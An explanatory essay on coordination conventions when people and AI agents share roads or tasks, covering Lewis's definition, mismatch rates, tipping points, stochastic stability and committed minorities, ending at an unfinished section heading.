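# When AI agents and people follow different conventions

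## What a convention is, and what happens when a population has two

A convention is a shared way of solving a coordination problem, a situation where people do best if their actions fit together and more than one arrangement would work. Driving on the right is the standard example. Others are the meanings of words, railway gauges, and placing the fork to the left of the plate. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a teaching chapter, opens with the farmers' market in Madison, Wisconsin, where shoppers all walk counterclockwise past the stalls around the Capitol square. Clockwise would have worked just as well, but anyone who tries it now has to push through the crowd.

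Until recently, only people took part in such arrangements. Now automated vehicles share roads with human drivers, and software agents built on language models write messages and make bookings alongside people. These systems won't necessarily follow the conventions of the people they deal with. A mixed population is one in which people and AI agents meet and have to coordinate, and a mismatch is an encounter in which the two parties follow incompatible conventions. In a simple model where agents meet at random, a little algebra shows how often mismatches happen and whether they die out. The results depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements of any real road or office.

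### Lewis's definition

Most later writers start from *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, yet nobody ever agreed on their meanings, and nobody could have, since the first agreement would have required a language. So Lewis looked for a kind of convention that requires no agreement, and found it in everyday coordination problems. Suppose several drivers use the same two-lane roads. None of them much cares whether the rule is left or right, but each keeps to whichever side most of the others use. Once a pattern starts, every uneventful trip gives drivers more reason to expect the same next time, and that expectation is their reason to keep conforming.

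The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the full definition. Take a population P whose members keep finding themselves in some situation S. A regularity R in their behaviour is a convention if these five things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects all the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
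4. As long as at most one person is out of step, everyone would rather that person conformed as well.
5. There is another regularity, R′, incompatible with R, about which everyone would have the same preference if nearly all of them followed it.

All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

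Clause 5 requires a convention to be arbitrary, meaning that some other behaviour could have served the same purpose. Eating and sleeping are not conventions because nothing else could replace them. Clause 4 excludes patterns that hold only because some people put up with them. Keeping right on the road satisfies clause 4 because drivers who keep right want every other driver to keep right too.

In the driving game, two drivers approach each other and each must pick a side of the road. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise each gets 0. The two drivers always get the same payoff, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

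| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Left-left and right-right are both equilibria, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. In *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009) point out a third equilibrium, where both drivers toss a coin. Every choice does equally well against a coin-tosser, so neither driver gains by changing, even though half of all encounters end badly. Lewis mentions the same case in a parenthesis, where a driver may go "where he pleases" if the others are about evenly divided.

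Lewis's clauses describe creatures that have expectations and preferences, and critics have complained that they demand too much even of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Tyler Burge, who imagined an isolated society that believes its own language is the only possible one. That language is surely still conventional. The economist Robert Sugden instead treats conventions as stable strategies, which are behaviours that persist even when a few members of the population try something else. This definition is more useful for mixed populations because it doesn't depend on whether a car expects anything. It requires only that each party does best to follow the behaviour because the others follow it, and that a different behaviour would have worked as well if all had followed that one.

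### Keeping right, queueing and stopping at the sign

People confuse conventions with norms and laws, partly because the same behaviour can be all three at once. A norm is a rule that people enforce on one another through approval or sanction, whether or not following it is in each person's own interest. A useful test is to ask what one person would gain by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it.

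A driver who keeps left when everyone else keeps right risks a head-on collision and a fine. Lewis considers whether the fine makes keeping right something other than a convention. He concludes that it doesn't, because drivers would keep right without the fine to avoid a collision. If everyone else drove on the left, Lewis would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol", because the danger of a collision outweighs the fine.

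Queueing, by contrast, is mostly a social norm. Someone who walks to the front gains several minutes because everyone else is standing in line. People are kept from doing this by the glares of others in the queue or by their own discomfort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), following a convention serves a person's immediate interest, while following a social norm almost never does. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people who comply with a norm believe that enough others comply and that enough others think they ought to. A convention requires only the first belief. Some details of queueing are still conventional, such as whether a shop has one line or a line for each till. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, use "norm" more broadly for any learned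 procedure for acting together, including waiting in line. They contrast norms with rules imposed by an authority, such as the law for a four-way stop.

A driver who stops completely at a stop sign on an empty road is following a law. There is nobody to coordinate with, and rolling through would save a few seconds. The reason for stopping also doesn't depend on how many drivers stop fully at other junctions. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, use this to define legal norms: following one is an individual's decision, and the rule still holds when few people follow it. But drivers at a stop sign also rely on conventions, such as who goes first when two cars have stopped. In a town where most drivers roll through, the driver behind may expect the car ahead to do the same, so a car that stops completely obeys the law but violates a local expectation.

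Behaviours also drift from one category to another. Mellema and colleagues describe pedestrians who start keeping right out of habit, continue because it stops them bumping into people, and end up thinking it the proper way to walk. A walker who keeps right on an empty street at midnight would be a sign that a norm has formed. Verbeek (2009), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, distinguishes conventions from norms by how people react to a breach. A visitor to London who asks a stranger for directions in English and finds that the stranger doesn't speak it is surprised and adjusts, whereas people resent a breach of a norm. Verbeek thinks most conventions turn into norms fairly quickly, because people who rely on one another's behaviour come to feel entitled to it. Lewis expected the same. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not part of what defines a convention, and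 that rational agents could follow one forever without reproaching anybody.

If Verbeek is right, a mismatch can cause offence as well as a failed encounter. It is less clear whether people would take offence at a machine's behaviour, because Verbeek also observes that people don't resent things like volcanoes, only those they regard as fellow agents.

### How often two conventions collide

Lewis defines a convention relative to a population, so two populations can have different conventions. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, which does no harm because they seldom use the same road. If both groups drove on one road, clause 1 would fail for the merged population. It would no longer have a convention about which side to drive on, even though each group's habit worked at home.

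Let x be the share of a large population that follows the second convention. Suppose that these are the AI agents, that everyone else is a person on the first convention, and that meetings pair members at random. A meeting fails if it brings together one of each. The chance of drawing an AI agent and then a person is x(1 − x), and the chance of drawing them in the opposite order is the same, so the share of all meetings that end in mismatch is

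2x(1 − x).

AI agents and people fail at different rates. An AI agent fails whenever its partner is a person, which happens with probability 1 − x. A person fails whenever their partner is an AI agent, which happens with probability x. At x = 0.1, 18% of all meetings fail, but each AI agent fails in 90% of its meetings and each person in 10%.

| Share of AI agents (x) | Each AI agent fails in | Each person fails in | All meetings that fail |
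|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 18% |

Among people, this imbalance normally eliminates a small minority convention. A visitor from abroad has the problem at nearly every encounter and learns the local convention, while the locals hardly notice the problem. A minority that cannot learn has the same 90% failure rate but keeps its convention.

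Random meeting is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that with probability r an agent meets its own kind for certain, and otherwise meets someone at random. Only the random meetings can fail, so the mismatch rate drops to

(1 − r)2x(1 − x).

With r = 0.5 and x = 0.1, the overall failure rate is 9%, and the AI agent's own failure rate falls from 90% to 45%. At r = 1 the two groups never meet, which is roughly the case for Britain and France.

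Sorting can also raise the failure rate. An AI system whose whole job is to deal with the public may never meet another AI system. If none of them do, all their meetings are with people and all fail, so the overall rate rises to 2x, or 20% when AI systems make up a tenth of the population. (This holds as long as they are no more than half of it.) The rate therefore depends on what the AI agents are used for. Delivery robots moving around a depot together at night have fewer mismatches per meeting than the same robots on a crowded pavement.

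### When switching pays

Lewis did not require the alternatives to be equally good, only good enough that everyone would go along with whichever one the others followed. Let a match on the new convention pay a and a match on the old one pay b, and let a mismatch pay nothing. An agent on the new convention matches with probability x and can expect ax per meeting. An agent on the old one can expect b(1 − x). The new convention is the better choice when ax is greater than b(1 − x), which rearranges to

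x > b/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the tipping share. It is one half if the two conventions have equal payoffs, one third if the new convention's payoff is twice the old one's, and one tenth if it is nine times the old one's. Whenever a exceeds b, the tipping share is below one half, and the new convention is also the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to follow either one. Game theorists call this property risk dominance. The tipping share is calculated from a model, and it can differ from the critical mass, which is the smallest committed minority that overturns an established convention in an experiment or simulation.

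The comparison shows which way an agent would like to move at a given moment. Predicting where the whole population ends up requires a rule for how behaviour changes over time, usually the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. It originally described natural selection, but social scientists interpret it as a model of learning or imitation, in which behaviours with above-average payoffs become more common.

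The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from the rule that a behaviour's share in the next round equals its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If 60% of drivers in the driving game keep right, the average payoff is 0.6 for keeping right, 0.4 for keeping left, and 0.52 across the population. The share keeping right then rises to 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.52, or about 69%, in the next round, and to 84% and 96% in the two rounds after that.

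If the changes in each round are small, they blend into a continuous flow. Leaving out the division by the average, which affects the speed and not the direction, the share on the new convention changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[ax − b(1 − x)].

With a and b both equal to 1, this becomes x(1 − x)(2x − 1), the form that Baek and colleagues derive for their traffic game. The expression is zero at x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1, so a population in any of these states stays there unless something disturbs it. The state at ½ is unstable. If the share rises to 51%, the last factor turns positive and the share keeps growing, and if it falls to 49%, the factor turns negative and the share shrinks until the convention is gone. Near 0 or 1, small deviations fade. With unequal payoffs, the unstable point moves from one half to the tipping share, and the rest of the argument still holds.

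So if everyone adapts, two conventions do not coexist in a population for long. Baek and colleagues note that this conclusion assumes full mixing, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else. People who mostly meet their neighbours can keep a local convention that would disappear in a fully mixed population.

### When some agents never change

Suppose 30% of the population are AI systems that always follow the new convention, perhaps because their developer fixed their behaviour before release or because they can't learn from a bad encounter with a stranger. The other 70% are people who follow the old convention but are free to switch. The two conventions are equally beneficial.

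A person who stays on the old convention matches in 70% of meetings and would match in only 30% after switching, so no one switches. Each AI system fails to match in 70% of its meetings and would do better on the old convention, but it doesn't switch either. As a result, 42% of all meetings (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) end in a mismatch, and that rate continues indefinitely.

Everyone would do better if all the people moved to the new convention, because every meeting would then succeed. But the first people to move would go from failing 30% of the time to failing 70% of the time. They would benefit only if enough people moved together to carry the new convention past half of the population, which would take another 20% of the total, or two in every seven people. Otherwise, the new convention would have to be much better than the old one, because the tipping share drops below 30% only when a is more than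 two and a third times b.

As AI systems' share of the population rises from 30% towards 50%, the mismatch rate rises from 42% towards 50%. Just past the halfway mark, people gain by switching to the AI systems' convention, and once they have all switched, the mismatches stop. In a population on this path, mismatches are most common just before they disappear, so the trend could easily mislead anyone who judges by it.

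How firmly people keep to a convention depends on how they revise their choices. In the calculation above, they compare payoffs and choose the better option. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated coordination games in which some agents never change and the rest copy one another, with varying attention to payoffs. The old behaviour could survive a large block of unchanging agents when copying tracked payoffs closely, but a much smaller block was enough to displace it when copying tracked them loosely. People who pick up habits without much regard to results might therefore switch to the machines' convention while the machines' share of the population is still too small to move people who compare payoffs carefully.

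The model also leaves out some ways of living with two conventions, such as telling the parties apart. Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, once had a telephone system that cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other party waited. This was a single convention that assigned different actions to different roles. People who can recognise an AI agent in time could likewise treat machines one way and each other another way. The 42% would then vanish, though people would have to learn two habits. This might work for correspondence, but not on a two-lane road, where a driver has to choose a lane before the next car comes into view.

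Talking also helps, at least between people. Yu and Thompson put 1,348 people into pairs and had each pair choose spots in a virtual car park over many rounds. Two players who picked the same spot incurred a large penalty, and two who picked different spots of the same colour got a discount. Before starting, each player learned one of three elaborate procedures for deciding who takes which spot, so some pairs shared a procedure and others did not. Of the pairs who had learned the same procedure and could confer halfway through, 59% used it successfully. Mismatched pairs preserved the procedures they had learned well when they could confer, but those who could not talk tended to lose them or keep only a simplified version. Some of these silent pairs fell back on a cruder rule, for instance that one player always takes the cheapest spot, which avoided crashes but left the other player permanently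 worse off. The two-convention model does not include this third outcome. All the participants were human, so the experiment does not show whether a person and an AI agent would arrive at the same simplification without talking.

### What a mismatch costs

The mismatch rate gives every failure the same weight, but some mismatches do far more harm than others. The expected harm per meeting is the mismatch rate multiplied by the average harm per mismatch.

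If one car in a thousand on a two-lane road keeps to the wrong side, the formula gives a mismatch in only 0.2% of meetings. But a driver who passes a thousand oncoming cars in a day should still expect to meet one wrong-side car head on, and that car will crash into the first vehicle that fails to swerve. Where a mismatch means a crash, no population could keep a 42% mismatch rate for long, because the participants would be dead or off the road, or the authorities would have stepped in. A permanent mix of conventions is believable only where people can survive many mismatches and so put up with them.

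Railways have operated with two conventions at once. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) gives the example of Australia, where New South Wales and Victoria used different track gauges until late in the twentieth century, and every train between Sydney and Melbourne had to go through a mechanical changeover. Each mismatch caused delay and expense but no deaths, and the arrangement lasted for generations.

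A misunderstanding can do less harm than a delay or far more, and the parties may not notice it. If one party writes 3/4 for the third of April and the other reads it as the fourth of March, neither sees a problem until someone misses an appointment. The replicator equation assumes that low payoffs drive agents away from a convention. But a failure doesn't drive them away if nobody traces it to the convention, so even agents that are able to adapt may not.

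One pair of conventions can also produce several kinds of failure. Verbeek's example is a crossroads where two cars arrive together. The best outcome is for one to go and the other to wait. If both wait, they lose time, and if both go, they crash. Suppose people give priority to the car on the right and AI agents give it to the car on the left. When a person comes from the right and an AI agent from the left, each has priority under its own convention, so both go and they crash. When the sides are reversed, both wait. If the two arrangements are equally common, half of the mismatches are crashes and half are standoffs. With AI agents at 10% of the traffic, 9% of all meetings are crashes and 9% are standoffs, and almost all the harm comes from the crashes.

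*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental game with this difference in losses. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first earns 50 more. A collision resets both scores to zero, then takes 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. The pair can therefore finish with a combined total of up to 150 points if they cross smoothly, but a crash leaves them with minus 250.

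The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people, then had five language models, mostly their makers' lighter and cheaper versions, take one player's place at thousands of decision points. Three of the models raised the estimated risk of collision and got through first no more often than people did. A fourth also raised the risk but got through first more often. GPT-5.4-Mini was too cautious, with fewer predicted collisions and fewer first crossings than people. Counting only failed encounters would treat its hesitation as equal to the others' recklessness, even though hesitating causes a short delay and recklessness can mean hitting a pedestrian. The human side of each encounter was a recording that could not react to the model, so these results probably exaggerate how often a live encounter would go wrong. Coordination improved in all five models when the researchers added three principles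 drawn from successful human games to the prompt.

The tipping share also depends on how bad a mismatch is. The formula b/(a + b) applies when a mismatch has a payoff of zero. If the payoff is c instead, the tipping share is (b − c)/(a + b − 2c). Suppose the new convention is twice as good as the old, with a = 2 and b = 1. The tipping share is one third when c = 0 and 11/23, or about 48%, when c = −10. It approaches one half as mismatches get worse. When a mismatch is deadly, people deciding whether to switch have to consider almost entirely what the majority is doing, rather than which convention is better.

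## Which convention prevails in the long run

If everyone in a well-mixed population adapts, the convention that starts above its tipping share eventually takes over. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing what share of people followed each convention at the start, and for most real conventions nobody recorded that. In the early 1990s, several game theorists tried to predict which convention a population would end up with from the payoffs of the coordination game alone, regardless of where the population began.

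They were also tired of games with too many equilibria. Theorists had tried to reduce the number with "refinements", extra conditions on how a rational player would behave. But as Sandholm and Pauzner (1997) recount in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, most refinements did not narrow the equilibria to one, and different refinements left different equilibria.

The new idea was to let players occasionally make mistakes. No convention is then completely secure, because enough players could err at once to move the population to another one. Some conventions take more errors to upset than others, and in the long run a population should spend most of its time in the one that is hardest to upset.

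### A better convention and a safer one

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives the payoff to the hunter who picks the row, using the numbers from *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010).

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
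|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both do better when they hunt stag, so that equilibrium is payoff-dominant. But a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so hare is risk-dominant. The better convention differs from the safer one here because a mismatch gives the stag hunter nothing and the hare hunter 3.

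If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter can expect 4p per meeting and a hare hunter can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Hunting stag is therefore better only when p is above two thirds.

### Young's adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how people with little information and only modest reasoning ability could arrive at a convention. They don't need the common knowledge in Lewis's definition. Each round goes like this:

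1. Chance brings together one player for each role in the game.
2. Each player looks at a random sample of k plays from the last m rounds.
3. Each picks whatever would do best if the opponent behaves like the sample.
4. Now and then, with a small probability ε, a player does something else instead.

Without step 4, if the last m rounds were all stag, every possible sample is all stag, so everyone keeps hunting stag. The same holds for hare. Young proved that in a broad class of games, play without step 4 always reaches a fixed point of this kind, provided the samples are small enough compared with the memory.

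Because the samples are incomplete, players can escape repeated failures to coordinate. Bokrantz describes two players who have to settle which of them yields, and who have so far always both yielded or both refused. If each consults the whole record, they will draw the same conclusion and keep failing forever. With partial samples, they will eventually see different parts of the record, and one will yield while the other goes ahead.

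With mistakes, the population can move from one convention to the other. Suppose everyone hunts stag and each player samples 12 plays from the record. Once about four of the 12 are hare, stag loses its advantage. A player who draws four mistakes therefore hunts hare on purpose, and others can then sample that choice. Switching from hare to stag takes about eight mistakes. However small ε is, the population will sometimes switch in either direction, but it leaves stag far more often than it leaves hare. As ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time spent at hare approaches 100%.

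A state with this property is called stochastically stable. Young proved that in games with two players, two choices and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. Young later applied the theory to the history of driving in Europe.

The proof depends on how players sample past plays. Bokrantz reports a variant by Hurkens in which a player can draw the same past play more than once. A single mistake can then fill a whole sample, so it may be enough to leave either convention, and both are stochastically stable.

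### Thirty hunters

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached the same prediction in a different way. They modelled a fixed population whose members move towards whichever convention is currently doing well, apart from occasional random switches, which they called mutations. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives a simplified version that makes the arithmetic easy. Everyone starts each period following the same convention. Each agent then independently switches with probability ε, and afterwards everyone adopts the convention that does best against the resulting mix.

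If 30 agents in a stag hunt all hunt stag and ten err, the share hunting stag falls to two thirds, which is exactly the border between the two conventions. If all 30 hunt hare, 20 must err to reach the same border. Either number may be one higher, depending on how ties are broken. With an error rate of one in ten, the binomial distribution gives the chance of either number of errors in a single period.

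| Everyone starts on | Errors needed | Chance per period | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | about 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 periods |
| Hare | about 20 | 0.00000000000011 | 9 trillion periods |

In the long run, this population hunts stag in about one period out of four billion. Lowering the error rate ε makes stag even rarer, because switching to stag takes ten more errors than switching away from it, and each extra error multiplies the probability of the switch by another factor of ε. Hunting hare is therefore stochastically stable, even though every agent would be better off if they all hunted stag.

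### If people err more in one convention than in the other

This all assumes that agents err at the same rate whichever convention they are in. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, found this assumption hard to defend. Theorists mostly explain these errors, which they call mutations, as experiments. But people who already get the best payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people stuck in a worse convention might do so in the hope of escaping it.

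They proved that if error rates can vary freely with the state of the population, any outcome that could last without errors can also be the long-run outcome with them, given the right choice of small error rates. In the 30-agent hunt, if agents err one time in ten under the hare convention and one time in a hundred under the stag convention, leaving stag is about as rare as leaving hare, and either switch takes several trillion periods. If agents under the stag convention err slightly less often than that, stag prevails.

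For the prediction to change, the error rate among stag hunters generally has to fall below the square of the rate among hare hunters. Once errors are rare, it isn't enough for stag hunters to err half as often as hare hunters. In Bergin and Lipman's example, which has slightly different payoffs, the exponent is 3/2 rather than 2.

*State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* (Ille, 2015) offers a partial defence of the original prediction, which still holds in symmetric games like this one. In its model, the error rate depends on how much people lose by making an error. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters gets 3 instead of 4, losing 1, while a lone stag hunter among hare hunters gets 0 instead of 2, losing 2. People would therefore be more careful in the hare convention, which makes it even harder to leave.

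But when an error has almost no consequences, people have little reason to avoid it, and the error rate will be well above zero. Ille finds that with such a high error rate, a population choosing between two conventions that are about equally hard to leave can hover around a mixture and never form a convention.

In the stag hunt, which convention prevails depends on why people experiment. Stag can win if people experiment because they are dissatisfied, but hare wins more easily than before if they do it because they lose little by trying something else. More mathematics won't settle which is the case, so someone would have to measure how often people deviate under each convention.

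### Copying a successful neighbour

Agents might also copy others instead of working out best replies. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille puts players on a grid where each plays with its eight nearest neighbours. Each player then copies the neighbour who earned the most in the last round, unless the player earned at least as much.

Under this rule, stag hunting spreads across a straight border between stag hunters and hare hunters. A stag hunter at the border has five neighbours who hunt stag and three who hunt hare, and earns 20. A hare hunter just across the border has three neighbours who hunt stag and five who hunt hare, and earns 19, so the hare hunters there copy the stag hunters.

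Under best reply, the same border moves in the opposite direction. Five of the eight neighbours of the stag hunter at the border hunt stag, or 62.5%. That is less than two thirds, so this hunter switches to hare. The hare hunter across the border has even fewer stag-hunting neighbours and keeps hunting hare. The border moves differently because copiers look at what stag earns for someone whose neighbours already mostly hunt stag, while best-repliers look at what it would earn in their own position.

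Ille finds that the better convention generally wins when neighbourhoods are small, and that the safer one becomes more likely as players interact with more people. In a very large neighbourhood, everyone near the border faces about half stag hunters and half hare hunters. Hunting stag then earns an average of 2 per meeting and hunting hare earns 2.5, so the copiers switch to hare. Ille's main analysis leaves out errors, but simulations with a low error rate gave the same results.

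### The wait for a switch

Even a correct prediction about the long run is of little use if it takes too long to come true. Thirty stag hunters switch to hunting hare after about 2,200 periods on average. For 200 agents with the same error rate, in a game that also requires a third of them to err at once, Sandholm calculates an expected wait of 6.6 quintillion periods. If a period lasted one second, that would be about 200 billion years.

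Sandholm and Pauzner let the population grow, which makes switching even rarer because a third of a large group is less likely to err at once than a third of a small one. If the population grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow, switching eventually stops. If errors are also rare, the convention that lasts is almost certainly the one the population started with. So for large or growing populations, predicting which convention will last still requires knowing the population's history.

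The wait is much shorter when people deal mainly with their neighbours. Sandholm describes a model by Glenn Ellison in which agents stand in a circle and play only with the agent on either side. Suppose 12 agents all hunt stag, and two neighbours switch to hare by mistake. The agent on each side of the pair now has one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag. Hare is the best reply to an even split, so these two agents switch, then the next two, and after five rounds everyone hunts hare. Two errors would also be enough in a circle of a million, though hare would take longer to spread. To return to stag, at least half the circle would have to err at once. Of the models Sandholm surveys, only this kind makes a prediction that could come true within a realistic time.

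The result changes again if agents can learn both conventions. Sandholm compares this to learning a second language, which takes some effort but lets a person talk to anyone. In the stag hunt, an agent with one neighbour of each kind would average 3 by matching each neighbour and 2.5 by always hunting hare. Learning both is therefore worthwhile if the effort reduces the agent's payoff by less than 0.5 per round. Once an agent's neighbours can all hunt stag when required, that agent can drop hare and avoid this reduction. Sandholm shows that in a very similar game, this process leads the population to the better convention.

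Letting agents exchange messages before they play can also help, because those who prefer the better convention can recognise one another by a message that no one else uses. But in Sandholm's version of this model, the wait for the better convention again grows exponentially with the size of the population.

A population with neighbourhoods may also keep two conventions. In *The coexistence of conventions*, people meet at different points in a "social space", and if that space is uneven in certain ways, each convention can last in its own region. In *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, Neary and Newton (2017) find that on some networks, agents who prefer different conventions can end up following different ones. Sandholm left open whether two conventions would continue to coexist if people kept making mistakes.

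### When agents choose by different rules

In most of these models every agent follows the same rule, which probably wouldn't be true of a population of people and AI agents. In *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, Newton (2019) works out when a mixture of rules leaves the prediction unchanged.

The result depends on a property called asymmetry. Suppose some agents in a population hunt stag and others hunt hare. In the population's mirror image, everyone does the opposite, so an agent who hunts hare in the original hunts stag in the mirror image. That agent's rule is asymmetric towards hare if the agent is at least as likely to switch to hare in the mirror image as to switch to stag in the original, and if having more hare hunters around never makes a switch to hare less likely.

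Best reply with occasional random errors has this property in the stag hunt. A stag hunter switches to hare on purpose once more than a third of the others hunt hare, but a hare hunter switches to stag on purpose only once more than two thirds of the others hunt stag.

Newton proves that if every agent's rule is asymmetric towards hare, the whole population is too, and everyone hunting hare is stochastically stable. This holds even if the rules differ between agents or change over time. Agents can revise their choices together or separately, as long as those who revise together choose independently. For example, if some agents err at a flat rate while others follow the logit rule, under which a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the agent's payoff, the prediction stays the same, and there is no need to count errors again for the combined population.

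This is useful even for populations of people alone, because experiments that Newton cites found signs that people use both best reply and imitation. But the theorem requires all the rules to favour the same convention. Copying the most successful neighbour can favour stag, as it does on Ille's grid, and the theorem doesn't cover a population that combines such copiers with agents who best-reply. According to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, a mixture of learning styles can lead to outcomes that can't be predicted by studying each style alone.

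### Small samples and large ones

A population may never settle on one convention. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) models a very large population in which newcomers steadily replace existing members. Each newcomer observes a random sample of the others and adopts the best reply to what they do. If all the samples are the same size, and larger than one, the population almost always ends up on a single convention. If some newcomers observe only a few others and the rest observe a great many, the population can remain split between conventions.

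Suppose an agent gets 1.5 for matching another on the new convention, 1 for matching on the old one, and nothing for a mismatch. The new convention is then the better choice once more than 40% of the population follows it. Arigapudi and colleagues show that in this game the population can get stuck if between 50% and 60% of agents see only two others and the rest see a very large number.

Take 55% as an example. An agent who sees two others will adopt the new convention if even one of them follows it, because 1.5 is more than 1. An agent with a very large sample knows the true share of agents who follow the new convention, and adopts it only if that share is above 40%.

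If a few agents start following the new convention, it spreads at first because the agents with small samples have two chances to come across a follower. It stops growing when it reaches 2/11 of the population, or about 18%. At that point, about a third of the 55% of agents who have small samples see at least one follower. That is about 18% of all agents, so new followers only replace those who leave. The well-informed agents see that the share is far below 40% and correctly stay with the old convention. At this split, about 30% of all meetings fail, and this continues even though every newcomer is free to choose either convention. If the new convention had started above 40%, everyone would have ended up on it.

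The failure rate can be even higher when two groups prefer different conventions. In one of the paper's examples, each group values a match on its own favourite 20 times as much as a match on the other group's. Half of each group sees three people and the other half sees a thousand. The population can then settle into a state where 77% of each group sticks to its favourite and 65% of meetings fail.

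Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that agents with small samples never learn to take larger ones because new agents keep arriving, like first-time house buyers who deal with experienced investors, and because people tend to trust small samples too much. They offer housing and used-car markets as possible examples, but they didn't measure it there. Newton's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes the very long run as errors become vanishingly rare. In a very large population, agents who see only two others keep misjudging the population as a whole, no matter how much time passes.

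### Which assumptions AI agents could break

None of these models was built for AI systems, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. Their weakest assumption seems to be that agents err independently. Stag lasts about 2,200 periods among 30 independent hunters because ten of them rarely err at once. But if ten of the 30 are copies of one AI model, they may all misread a situation in the same way. If those ten always erred together, and did so one time in ten, stag would last only about ten periods. The average wait for a return to stag would also fall, from nine trillion periods to about 1.4 million. The population would still spend most of its time hunting hare, but it could change convention soon enough to matter in practice.

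Copies of a model could also share a memory. Two people rarely remember exactly the same past encounters, which helps them get unstuck when both keep yielding. Two copies that consult the same complete log might keep yielding to each other indefinitely, unless their designers add randomness or give them different roles.

An AI agent could have a larger or smaller sample than the people it deals with. If it had access to millions of records, it would be like the well-informed agents in Arigapudi and colleagues' model, and the people would be like those who see two or three others. An assistant that knows only its current conversation would have a smaller sample than people with years of experience. Either way, the population would contain the mix of large and small samples that can keep two conventions going.

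AI agents may also revise their behaviour at a different pace from people. People change their habits individually, whereas a developer can update every copy of a model at once or leave them all unchanged for a year. Newton's theorem covers groups that choose together only if the group's joint choice tends to favour the same convention as everyone else's choices. A developer who picks a convention for commercial reasons might not meet that condition.

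Finally, the payoffs might differ. An AI agent learns from whatever its developer rewards. If the developer treats a failed encounter as a small delay but the person risks an injury, the safer choice for the agent may not be the safer choice for the person. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) illustrates the effect of unequal payoffs with property in marriage. Husbands and wives can settle on his owning everything, her owning everything, or joint ownership. Sole ownership gives the owner a payoff of 5 and the other spouse 1, and joint ownership gives each spouse 3.

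Under sole ownership, the spouse with nothing will try joint ownership once a quarter of the other side proposes it. Joint ownership is harder to leave, because even the easiest way out requires three eighths of one side to offer to own nothing, at which point the other side does better by claiming everything. Joint ownership is therefore the stochastically stable arrangement. By the same logic, a convention that suited AI agents well and people badly would be fairly easy to displace, as long as the AI agents sometimes tried something else. If they never did, people would have no experience of a better arrangement to respond to.

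## How a committed minority can overturn a convention

In the long-run models, a convention falls when enough agents happen to make the same mistake at once, which may take billions of years in a large population. A committed minority makes this wait unnecessary because its members follow a different convention at every meeting, whatever anyone else does. This has the same effect as agents making the mistake in every round. AI systems that never change their behaviour would be such a minority. The evidence on how large the minority has to be comes from small online experiments with people, from language models playing one another, and from simulations, and nearly all of it uses the same game.

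### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to agree on a name for something, such as a face in a photograph. They never talk as a group. Each round goes like this:

1. Chance puts the players into pairs.
2. Both partners choose a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both partners gain. If not, both lose.
4. Each player sees the partner's choice and remembers it for a limited number of rounds.
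5. The pairs split up, and everyone gets a new partner.

Groups usually settle on one name, even though players see only their own meetings and earn nothing for bringing the whole group into agreement. A name that is slightly more common by luck also succeeds slightly more often, so players repeat it, which makes it more common still. The winning name is a convention because any other name would have worked as well.

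Once the group has settled on a name, researchers add players who always use a different one, to see how many it takes to make everyone else switch.

### Why a quarter can outweigh three quarters

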